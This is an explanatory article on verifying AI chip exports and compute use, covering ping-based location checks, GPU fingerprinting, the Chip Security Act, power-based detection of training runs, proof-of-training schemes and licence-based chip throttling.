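BIS can license a chip for a data centre in Singapore, but it has few ways to find out whether the chip stays there. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters in 2025 that the agency "has no idea which chips they should be targeting" once they are overseas. He wanted a way to separate exported chips that are very probably where they should be from those worth investigating. Knowing roughly which country a chip is in would be enough for that.

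GPS works badly for checking a chip's location. Satellite signals are too weak to get through the walls of most data centres, and a dishonest owner can fake them with about $200 of equipment, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. An internet address is also easy to disguise. Most proposals instead measure how long a signal takes to travel, because nobody can make it travel faster than light.

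### Timing a signal

Ping-based location verification works like this:

1. A regulator or manufacturer sets up trusted servers, called landmarks, at known places.
2. A landmark sends the chip a challenge that contains a fresh random number, and starts a timer.
3. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and sends it back.
4. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature, which shows that the answer came from the right chip.
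5. The landmark converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and the challenge has to go both ways:

```
maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond
```

If a chip answers a landmark in Singapore within 3 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 1.5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 300 km. Parts of Malaysia and Indonesia are also within that distance, so the result doesn't prove that the chip is in Singapore. But it rules out China, because even the island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away. A very cautious regulator might allow for a radio link, which can carry signals at close to 300 km per millisecond. That would raise the limit to 450 km, which still rules out China.

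A second landmark gives a second circle, and the chip must be somewhere in the overlap. IAPS puts the precision of such methods at 10 km to 1,000 km, depending on the calculation and the network. GPS can be accurate to a few metres, but export officials don't need that much precision.

### Why delays only work one way

A chip that has never left Singapore could produce any of the times in this table:

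| Round trip to a landmark in Singapore | Greatest possible distance | Could the chip be in Hainan? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 milliseconds | 300 km | No |
| 12 milliseconds | 1,200 km | No |
| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | Yes |

Queues at busy routers, indirect cable routes, and the time the chip takes to sign its answer all add delay, which makes the chip look farther away than it is. The 30-millisecond result therefore fails to rule out China, but it doesn't show that the chip is there. The landmark can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest answer, since a single answer that is fast enough would rule out China.

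A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, needs at least 26 milliseconds to answer a query from Singapore through fibre, whatever software it runs. An owner who wants to cheat can add to that delay but can't reduce it. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* points out that adding delay would only enlarge the area where the chip might be, which would itself look suspicious.

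This guarantee depends on the regulator assuming the highest speed that physics allows. Ordinary internet traffic is slower, and assuming a lower speed, such as 100 km per millisecond, would give smaller, more useful circles. But IAPS warns that an owner could exceed the assumed speed with dark fibre, a private cable that carries no one else's traffic. If the regulator assumed 100 km per millisecond, a chip 250 km away on a good private cable would appear to be only 125 km away.

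That error could matter in Vietnam, which is on a smuggling route that investigators have traced. Hanoi is about 140 km from the Chinese border. To rule out China with the safe assumption, a landmark in Hanoi would have to receive the chip's reply within about 1.4 milliseconds, and one indirect cable might delay the reply past that limit even if the chip were just across the city. The method works much better for countries far from China than for its neighbours, unless landmarks are very close to the data centres.

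A chip that doesn't respond to a location check may have been smuggled, but it may also be broken, switched off or part of a secure network with no outside connection. IAPS treats a missing response as a reason to investigate. It considered checking that a chip is outside a restricted country feasible in the near future, but finding a chip without knowing where to look is much harder.

### Making sure that the right chip answers

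Without the signature in step 3, an owner could send an H100 to Shenzhen and leave a cheap computer in Singapore to respond in its place. The signature prevents this as long as the key stays inside the chip. The cheap computer could forward each challenge to Shenzhen for signing, but the detour would add at least 26 milliseconds to the response time. If the owner extracts the key, the cheap computer can sign the challenges itself, and every check will place the chip in Singapore.

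In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) try to remove this dependence on a secret key by recognising a GPU from tiny manufacturing differences. They note that NVIDIA's confidential-computing system, which holds the keys, isn't designed to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip.

The program makes the GPU's many processing units compete repeatedly to add 1 to a shared counter. Each unit records the number it found there, which shows its place in the order. Because no two chips are exactly alike, the order differs from one GPU to the next, so the list of results serves as a fingerprint.

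If a chip had only one fingerprint, its owner could record it and replay it at every check. The program therefore starts from a random number, called a seed, which determines how long each unit waits and which of its threads joins the race. A different seed produces a different fingerprint. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would record its fingerprints for many seeds. A landmark would later send the chip one of those seeds, time how long it takes to answer, and compare the answer with the record.

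Tee and Happel tested this on 24 H200s rented through a cloud service. They ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, 480 runs in total. For each GPU and seed, they treated eight runs as the manufacturer's record and the other two as later checks. They identified the right GPU 98.8 percent of the time from a single check, and every time when they used the better match of the two checks.

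This is a promising result from a small sample. The 95 percent confidence interval for the perfect score goes down to 98.5 percent, so the true error rate could be as high as 1.5 percent. At that rate, each round of checks on 100,000 chips would produce 1,500 mistakes, although repeating the check should correct many of them. A larger population would also contain more chips that resemble one another. Tee and Happel still want to find out whether a fingerprint survives transport, years of use and changes in temperature.

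Timing is a more serious problem, and for now it makes the fingerprint much less useful for locating a GPU than for identifying one. The fingerprinting program takes about 2.9 seconds, which the landmark has to allow for before it works out the distance. An owner who made the program 1 percent faster, perhaps by running the chip above its normal speed, would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 km. That is farther than from Singapore to Shenzhen. Tee and Happel recognise that the method is secure only if nobody can speed up the program or simulate the chip.

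One proposal is to develop many different fingerprinting programs, so that someone who had defeated all the known ones might still be caught by a new one. Another approach is to check whether machines stay together. Semiconductor Engineering describes systems that regularly confirm that their neighbours are still there. This would expose someone who removed a few servers from a large order, but it doesn't reveal where the group is, so a smuggler could avoid notice by moving the whole group at once.

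### Inspectors or pings?

The most thorough comparison of these options comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published it in 2026 as *Tracking AI Chips*, and Feldgoise explained the findings in an interview with Tavenner. They reviewed five categories of method:

- physical inspections, in which someone visits the data centre
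- mail-in inspections, in which the owner sends in chips for checking
- video inspections
- inventory management tools, which keep track of a company's equipment
- geolocation, which includes GPS, pinging and methods that infer a chip's position from the networks it connects to

The paper judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pinging met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. The security concern is plausible for video inspections, because the person filming may be the one who sold the chips. The paper recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria, which currently means physical inspections or pinging.

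The CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare what pinging and physical inspections would cost and how many diverted chips each would detect. In every scenario, pinging detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections did.

All 10 million scenarios come from the same model, so their number makes this sound more certain than it is. The result still makes sense, because a landmark can check every chip in a building several times a day for almost nothing, while an inspector has to travel there and usually has time for only a sample. If 20 chips have disappeared from a data centre that should have 1,000, an inspector who looks for 50 of the 1,000 at random has about a 65 percent chance of noticing that any are missing. Smugglers have already put false labels on NVIDIA chips, so the inspector also has to do more than read labels. Checking a signature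 produced by each chip would be safer.

Feldgoise and his colleagues rank pinging first, but he says it has "serious limitations that reduce its usefulness". It can produce leads for investigators and force smugglers to spend money getting around it, but he says nobody can know how much smuggling this would deter. He and his colleagues also want to keep physical inspections as a supplement, especially for following up on suspicious results. This seems right, because a chip's failure to respond is a reason to visit but not evidence of a crime.

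### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make such checks compulsory. The act is now part of the negotiated defence bill.

The original Senate text of the Chip Security Act required chips to have "location verification" within 180 days. Later versions are looser. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which calls for a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably verify whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, "to the maximum extent practicable". The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, such as periodic audits at the buyer's site. The Commerce Department decides which mechanisms qualify.

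Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and pings as the main practical ways to check a chip's location. A company attestation appears to be a company's own statement about its chips, which is much weaker evidence than an attestation signed by the chip. If Commerce accepted such statements without checking them, the law would add little to the paperwork that smugglers already falsify.

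Rehman, a blogger who has no legal experience and describes the post as not deeply researched, also compares the bill's deadlines with those in the 2025 version:

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips need a security mechanism | 180 days after the Act becomes law | One year |
| Companies must report possible diversion or tampering | Rule due in 180 days | Rule due in one year |
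| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms it finds appropriate | Compulsory | Optional, within two years of the assessment |

A June 2026 amendment to the defence bill, on file with the US House of Representatives, keeps the one-year deadline for the first requirement. If the Act became law on these terms in December 2026, companies might not need a basic mechanism until December 2027, and stronger ones might not be compulsory until about the end of 2030. These are the latest dates allowed, and Commerce could act sooner. A year should be enough for simple measures. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a range of checks that could be in place in about that time.

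Rehman's best criticism is of the word "periodic", because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can hide what they shouldn't see, or borrow chips for the day to replace missing ones. Nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits as well as scheduled ones for this reason, but the bill doesn't require short-notice visits for chips. Rehman also wants Commerce to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip, which the March text allows but does not require.

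The rules apply when a company exports a chip or transfers it to or within a foreign country, so they would not cover a chip that stays in the United States. They also seem to leave out the many chips already abroad, unless someone moves them again.

Supporters and opponents disagree about whether the Act would let someone switch chips off. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, says in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the clause that the group quotes only bars anyone from reading the Act as requiring mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functionality, such as kill switches or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. On this wording, NVIDIA would not have to build a kill switch to comply, but it could still add one voluntarily.

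The June amendment could also benefit exporters, because it calls for a report that would include any recommendations for relaxing the rules on which countries may receive chips with security mechanisms. IAPS similarly argues that reliable location checks could reduce the need to restrict sales to entire countries. Data centre operators in countries that the US government distrusts might then have a reason to want the checks.

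### Would it work?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

NVIDIA's engineers may be more optimistic. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that NVIDIA representatives had privately said the company could implement the measures. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America, which relayed the interview, notes that the representatives never put this in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond when asked to confirm it. Foster's account is useful, but he is not neutral because he wants the bill to pass.

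NVIDIA's public statements and products support at least part of what he said. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, the company has acknowledged that a system for sending limited information about a chip's location and configuration would be technically feasible. In December 2025, NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. The company confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip is in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling.

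The cost also looks manageable. AI Frontiers reports that NVIDIA would only need to update the firmware, because the chips already have the hardware to communicate. A former Intel firmware engineer told the publication that this would take little work. Fewer than 500 landmarks could cover the world with good accuracy. IAPS estimated that setting up a software-only system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million, about the price of 30 of the restricted chips that Chinese universities bought. That figure seems low for a system that also has to deal with false alarms. If 1 percent of 100,000 chips gave a suspicious result, investigators would have to look into 1,000 cases.

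The association's claim that tracking may be infeasible is weak, at least for the basic version, but its claim that nobody has tested tracking is stronger. Fleet Intelligence works for customers who choose to install it and have no reason to lie, which is little evidence that a compulsory system would work on customers who might fake a location, extract a key or unplug a chip. One way to find out would be to pay a skilled team to try to cheat the system before the whole industry has to rely on it.

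Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* goes further than the association and argues that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale, because they sit inside servers in complicated data centres that outsiders can't easily see into. This objection is more convincing against continuous tracking of every chip than against a daily check that a chip is still outside China. The bill doesn't require continuous tracking, and Commerce could accept periodic audits instead. The article's argument about what officials could conclude from a chip's location is much stronger.

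### The right place, but whose work?

The article's example is a GPU in a Singapore server. It could be running cloud services for an American company or be part of a training cluster that an intermediary with ties to China controls. In both cases the chip would return a valid signature to the landmark in 3 milliseconds.

A location check doesn't identify who is using a chip, and cloud rental makes this a common problem. The landmark server times only its own signal to the chip and back, so the result is the same whether the person renting the GPU is in Singapore or Shanghai. A smuggler who can no longer move chips unnoticed may instead buy them legally, leave them where they are and rent them to the same customers. Location checks would then have stopped the smuggling, but those customers would still have access to the computing power.

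The record of users that Rehman wants to make compulsory would help a little, because it would attach a name to each location. That name would usually belong to the company that bought the chip, which may have thousands of customers. An inspector inside the building can learn more by asking to see contracts and customer records. These would show who paid to use the chip last month, but perhaps not who was behind the account.

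Supporters consider it an advantage that pings reveal so little. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that the method doesn't disclose a chip's exact position or the data it is processing. Companies would be far less willing to accept a check that sent their customers' work to a government server. But officials can't judge the work without seeing it. The two laboratories that load the same protein-design program, one to make a vaccine and the other a poison, could rent neighbouring GPUs in Singapore, and both chips would pass every location check.

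## Can an outsider tell what a chip is computing?

A location check can show that a chip is in Singapore, but not what it is computing. An inspector could ask the owner, but the owner may have a reason to lie. Researchers have therefore tried workload classification, which means inferring what a chip is computing from outward signs, such as how much electricity it draws.

Most of the research tries to distinguish training from inference, because many proposed rules apply only to large training runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks that countries could use to verify compliance with such rules, including monitoring built into the chips.

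### Why training leaves a trace

Inference needs only a forward pass, in which the network turns data into an output. Training adds two steps. In the backward pass, the chip starts from the error in the output and calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect that error. In the parameter update, it changes the parameters to reduce the error.

The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. For a model with a billion parameters, processing one token (a word or part of a word) takes roughly:

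```
forward pass:   1 billion parameters × 2 FLOP = 2 billion FLOP
backward pass:  about twice as much           = 4 billion FLOP
training total:                                 6 billion FLOP
```

Training a model on a text takes about three times as much arithmetic as just having the model read it, and so more energy. But a power meter doesn't show how much text the chip has processed, so a chip that uses a lot of energy might be training a model, or it might be running a trained one on three times as much text.

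The pattern of power draw over time is more useful. During the parameter update, the chip mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so its power draw briefly drops. Chips that train a model together also have to exchange results after each step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this as a drop of about 30 percent, roughly once a second. A busy chatbot service has no regular rhythm like this, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

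### Four ways to look

NVIDIA's GPUs constantly produce readings of their own condition. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine of these readings, including power draw, temperature, clock speed and memory in use. They took each reading once a second, which doesn't measurably slow the chip. The readings contain nothing about the customer's model or data.

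The researchers made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop GPU to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as physics simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They used the labelled recordings to build a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of hundreds of decision trees. It was 98.2 percent accurate at classifying runs that were not used to build it as training or not, based on 30 seconds of readings. It missed about 1.1 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of everything else as training.

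This method only works if the readings are genuine. Software on the host computer collects them, so a data-centre owner could falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume that future hardware will protect and sign the readings, much as attestation signs a report of the software a chip has loaded.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200, so they didn't have to rely on the owner's software. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even on models new to it. The parameter update was the clearest sign of training.

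The probe took 10 million samples a second, but the results barely changed when the researchers kept only one sample in 256, so cheaper equipment might be enough. Access is a bigger problem, because the auditor has to get into the data centre, fit a probe and make sure nobody tampers with it. It is also unclear how well the method would work on other chips.

Both programs learned from examples of training, so they may miss training that looks different. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead modelled only the permitted work. The owner declares what the chip will do, and the verifier records the current supplied to the chip while it does that work. A program learns what those recordings look like and flags everything else. In this study, the permitted work was a small language model reading prompts and generating answers, and the recordings also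 included periods when the chip was idle.

On one H200, this method flagged at least 99.9 percent of five-second windows of prohibited training. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor that raised an alarm when three of five successive windows looked abnormal. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training that counted in the test, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

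The false-alarm result is limited because the chip was idle for nearly all of those 8.8 hours, including when the one false alarm occurred. Kimpson monitored less than half an hour of real inference. There were no false alarms in that time, but the true rate during inference could be as high as 6.3 an hour.

An alarm from this monitor also means only that the work is undeclared, not that it is training. When the chip ran non-AI programs that were not on the list, the monitor was in alarm more than 99 percent of the time. A university would have to declare and record every new physics simulation, so the method is better suited to a company that runs the same chatbot all day. Even that company would need to record its work on more than one day. In a smaller test, when the program had recordings from only one day, it flagged 29 percent of the same work on other days.

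Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, looked for signs of a GPU's activity that an observer could use without trusting the GPU or its host computer. The observer sends the chip a new problem, such as multiplying two large random matrices, and times the answer. A chip that is busy with something else takes longer. Another test checks whether data is in the GPU's own fast memory or has to come from elsewhere.

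These tests can show that a chip is busy or that its memory is full, but not which program is responsible. Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as heuristic indicators, not proofs. The puzzles also use electricity and take up computing time that the owner could otherwise sell.

| Study | What the observer measures | Result | What the observer has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine built-in readings | 98.2% accuracy, with 3.06% of other work wrongly flagged | The chip's readings |
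| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in the power cables | 97% accuracy | The probe |
| Kimpson | Current, compared with permitted work | At least 99.9% of prohibited training flagged | The probe and the recordings of permitted work |
| Monfared and colleagues | Time to solve puzzles, and memory speed | Signs of how busy a chip is | Neither the chip nor its host |

When researchers deliberately disguised training, detection fell in the hardest cases, to as low as 43 percent in Rahman and Tajdari's study.

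### Watching a whole building

Developers train the largest models on thousands of chips at once, and fitting a probe to each would be expensive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a single meter on a data centre's power supply. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96 percent of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. It needed only five minutes of data, at two readings a second. The researchers simulated the power data because real measurements from large data centres are proprietary, so the method still needs to be tested at a real data centre.

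*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) is more pessimistic about monitoring from outside the site. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, which doesn't distinguish it from other large electricity users, and the traffic between its chips stays on the internal network. These conclusions are compatible with the simulation because a fast meter at the site could detect the regular power fluctuations of training, even though total consumption reveals little about what the chips are doing.

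### 3,060 false flags

Suppose a regulator monitors 100,000 chips, all of them innocent. Rahman and Tajdari's false-positive rate and Kimpson's single false alarm would lead to:

```
100,000 chips × 3.06%                        = 3,060 false flags per check
100,000 chips ÷ 8.8 chip-hours per alarm     ≈ 11,000 false alarms per hour
```

The first figure is for one check lasting 30 seconds. The second is very uncertain because it relies on a single alarm.

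Now suppose that another 100 chips are secretly being used for training. The program would flag about 99 of them, along with the 3,060 it flags wrongly, so only about one flag in 32 would be correct, even though the program is 98.2 percent accurate. When so few chips are training, even a small error rate on the rest produces far more false flags than true ones, which is known as the base-rate problem.

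*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) estimates that one inspector could examine at least 1,000 chips a year. At that rate, three inspectors would need about a year to follow up the flags from one 30-second check.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives a probability that a chip is training, so the regulator could reduce false flags by flagging only chips with a very high probability. But it would then miss more chips that are training.

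### Checking again

Another option is to act only when a chip fails several checks in a row. If the errors were independent, this would work extremely well:

| Flags in a row before acting | Innocent chips flagged, out of 100,000 | Training chips caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,060 | 99 |
| 2 | 94 | 98 |
| 3 | 3 | 97 |

In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent. A program that resembles training at noon will probably still resemble it 30 seconds later. If 3 percent of the chips that aren't training run such programs, the regulator could keep flagging the same chips however often it repeats the check.

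Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested a more careful way to combine checks in their simulated data centre. They compared each five-minute window with 5,000 windows of innocent work and found the fraction, *p*, that looked at least as suspicious. They then gave the window a score:

```
score = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)
```

A typical innocent window, with *p* = 0.5, scores about 0.7. A window that looks more suspicious than 99 percent of innocent ones scores 5. The method multiplies the scores together and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Five scores of 5 in a row are enough, since their product is 3,125. Typical innocent windows lower the product. Because innocent scores average about 1, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below about 1 in 1,000, however long the regulator watches.

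The simulation produced 3 false alarms in 2,000 innocent days. Acting on every suspicious window would have produced about 3 false alarms per day, because 1 percent of a day's 288 five-minute windows would look suspicious. Using one meter for the building also helps, since the regulator needs only one verdict for all the chips inside.

The guarantee holds only if real innocent work resembles the simulated kind. Kimpson and colleagues warn that large batches of inference, or a non-AI program that repeats the same steps, could have a rhythm like training's. More monitoring would make such a program look more suspicious.

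Someone has to investigate these cases. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but doesn't prove a violation. The regulator could first ask the owner for records of the job, then re-run part of it, and send an inspector only if those steps didn't explain the alarm. A legitimate program could then go on a list of known false alarms for that site, much as astronomers searching for gravitational waves keep lists of interference. These steps would reduce visits, but the owner would have to reveal something about the work.

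### Checking the training that developers declare

Regulators could also require developers to declare their training runs and then check whether the declarations are true. Shavit proposed a detailed scheme for this in 2023:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware copies the part of the model that is in its memory. In Shavit's example, this happens about once every ten days. The owner keeps the copy, and the firmware stores a hash of it that the owner can't change.
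2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, which includes the data, the settings and regular checkpoints, or saved copies of the whole model.
3. An inspector chooses chips at random, confirms that nobody has tampered with them and reads the stored hashes.
4. The developer provides the transcript of the run that produced each snapshot.
5. The verifier re-runs a few short stretches of training from one checkpoint to the next and compares the results. They only have to be close, because small differences in how the hardware calculates add up.

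The developer may not want to show anyone the model or the data. Shavit therefore suggests re-running the training on a neutral cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Governments would also need a reliable register of who owns each chip, since inspectors can't sample chips they don't know about.

Random inspections work best against large training runs, because those use more chips. Training a model with as much compute as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would take about 121 H100s running at top speed for 30 days. If the owner had 100,000 chips, inspectors would need to check about 24,000 a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching such a run within a month. A run 400 times larger would occupy nearly half the chips, so about 60 checks a year would be enough.

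Workload classification might help to solve a problem with Shavit's scheme. The firmware should take snapshots only when a chip is training AI, but Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell training from other work, such as climate modelling. He therefore proposed exempting some chips from monitoring until somebody solved this problem. The 2026 classifiers could reduce the number of exemptions, if regulators can trust their results.

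The idea of re-running short stretches of training comes from proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 so that developers could prove they had trained a model themselves. Other researchers later passed the original test with fake transcripts. Shavit's version is harder to secure, because a developer who wants to hide a forbidden run knows its real transcript and may be willing to spend as much on a fake as on the training itself. He left finding a provably secure method as an open problem.

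### Cheaper checks and slow proofs

Later researchers have made partial re-running more practical. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record a small fingerprint of the model at every update and re-run a random 1 percent of the updates. If a developer falsified 300 updates, and re-running a false update always exposed it, the chance of escaping detection would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. In tests on models with up to 2 billion parameters, the system made training take at most 19 percent longer.

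Liu and Sharma built the system to help researchers trust one another's published results. Their practical version assumes that the trainer can't alter the checking program, even though it runs on the trainer's own computer. That assumption may be reasonable for a research leaderboard, but it is risky when the trainer is a government.

The trainer should also commit to the checkpoints before learning which stretches will be re-run, so that it can't prepare just those stretches. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer publishes a hash of the checkpoints, and the verifier then chooses the stretches using a random number that did not exist when the trainer published the hash. *OVIG* (2026) also makes the trainer commit to the checkpoints before auditors choose. Shavit suggested that developers could also commit to the training data in advance, but this is difficult with reinforcement learning, where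 a model learns from its own attempts and nobody knows the data beforehand.

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for a neutral cluster. It shows mathematically that someone performed a calculation correctly, without revealing the private data. Garg, Goel and colleagues formally defined such proofs for training in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023). Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one is slow. Xia, Xu and Wang report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) that proving a single step of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving a month of training would take the same hardware about 80 years.

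Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) are more optimistic about the largest models in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) makes the problem easier by proving only that a finished model reaches a claimed score on examples the auditor chose. This takes about two minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. The developer doesn't have to prove every training step, but the auditor learns much less about the training.

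Even perfect proof that a chip did its declared work wouldn't show that it did nothing else. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, investigated whether a power meter could reveal hidden work. On an A100, the energy per operation varied about twofold even within one number format, depending mostly on the numbers the chip multiplied. A high reading could therefore come from hidden work or from declared work that used more energy per operation.

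Power readings are much more informative when the verifier can also re-run the declared work. In the worst case, power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of what the chip could do in its declared format. (The figure can exceed 100 percent because the chip is faster in some other formats.) Re-running the declared work to measure its energy use reduced the figure to 34 percent, and adding every other restriction considered reduced it to 5.9 percent.

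*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes another combination, in which devices on the network cables record evidence of what the chips exchange. Verifiers then re-run random samples in isolated rooms. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a way to show, without revealing confidential work, that a data centre isn't training a frontier model. The method checks for a property that its authors argue inference naturally has and frontier training cannot have.

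### The same work for a different purpose

Suppose a hospital and a weapons laboratory each train a model of the same size on the same kind of chip. Both chips perform forward passes, backward passes and parameter updates, and both could draw power in the same pattern. A perfect classifier would label both workloads as training, which would not reveal what either model is for. Shavit pointed out that developers train socially useful and criminal models on identical hardware, so only the code or the data might reveal the purpose.

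A training transcript can reveal more than a power meter because it includes the data. An inspector could search it for code that exploits security flaws, or test the finished model on a list of dangerous tasks. These checks might expose a model trained on missile designs, but they would be less useful for a model that predicts how poisonous a molecule is. A drug company that wants to discard poisonous molecules and a poisoner who wants to find them could train that model on the same data and submit identical transcripts.

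A model's purpose may also change after training. Shavit points out that people can copy a finished model without leaving a trace and run it on consumer GPUs, which his scheme deliberately leaves unmonitored. Even on a monitored chip, the drug company's searches and the poisoner's would both register as inference.

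## Could a chip demand permission or refuse forbidden work?

A regulator can learn through monitoring that a company is secretly training a model, but it still has to make the company stop. That is hard if the chips are in an uncooperative country, and harder if nobody knows where they are. Some engineers have therefore proposed hardware that would enforce a rule immediately by cutting off some or all of a chip's computing power.

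### A licence that runs out

Intel already sells licences, under the name Intel On Demand, that unlock extra features in processors its customers own. Offline licensing would extend this idea to all of an AI chip's computing power. O'Gara and colleagues divide the system into a licence, a meter and a throttle. (This licence is a small digital file that the chip reads, not an export licence from BIS.) The parts would work together as follows:

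1. The chip's owner asks a licence provider, such as a regulator or the manufacturer, for permission to do a certain amount of computation.
2. The provider writes a licence that states the amount, the chip's identity number and a serial number, and signs it with a private key.
3. The owner loads the licence onto the chip. It can arrive on a memory stick, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection.
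4. The chip checks the signature, using a public key in memory that the owner can't alter. It also checks that the licence has the right identity number and a higher serial number than the last one.
5. The meter counts down as the chip works.
6. When the allowance runs out, the throttle stops the chip or slows it down until the owner loads a new licence. Ansari describes one version that would cut the chip to 1 percent of its normal performance.

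The checks in step 4 prevent an owner from forging a licence, sharing one among several chips or using the same one twice.

The meter could count arithmetic operations, memory traffic, energy or hours. O'Gara and colleagues report an argument that it should count clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, because they are easy to count and roughly track the number of operations. The match is loose because the clock also ticks while the chip waits for data. A cycle counter also lets an owner leave chips idle and save the allowance for a large job later. Petrie and Aarne suggest that usage reports could expose this, and a secure clock could give each licence an expiry date.

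*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made an early case for such licences. It proposed putting a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless its firmware was up to date and, where required, it had a current licence. The first versions could be firmware updates for chips exported to places with a high risk of smuggling. A chip that left its approved data centre would then stop working when its licence expired, unless the smuggler could get a new one. An export rule that now applies only at the point of sale would remain in effect for as long as the chip was in use.

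### 10^26 operations, two ways

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 FLOP per second, about the top speed of an H100 on 16-bit numbers. A regulator issues licences for 10^21 FLOP, and the company wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act:

```
speed of all the chips:   10,000 × 10^15    = 10^19 FLOP per second
time for the whole job:   10^26 ÷ 10^19     = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days
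work for each chip:       10^26 ÷ 10,000    = 10^22 FLOP
licences for each chip:   10^22 ÷ 10^21     = 10
time on one licence:      10^21 ÷ 10^15     = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days
```

The company would need new licences every 11.6 days, and 100,000 licences in total. If the regulator learned on day 50 that the model was becoming dangerous, it could refuse the next batch, and the chips would stop on day 58. Smaller licences would stop them sooner but require more frequent renewals. (Real programs don't reach a chip's top speed, so the job would take longer than 116 days.)

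Now suppose that the company has already trained the model and uses the same chips to run it as a chatbot. If the model has a trillion parameters, training takes about 6 trillion FLOP per token and inference about 2 trillion:

| | Training the model | Running the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Total computation | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Tokens processed | About 17 trillion | 50 trillion |
| Time at top speed | 116 days | 116 days |
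| Final count on each chip | 10^22 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Licences used by each chip | 10 | 10 |

The counters show the same number whether the company has built a powerful new model or answered customers' questions, so the regulator can't tell which it did. 50 trillion tokens would be enough for about 860 million answers a day at 500 tokens each. A regulator that refused licences because it suspected secret training might shut down a popular service instead.

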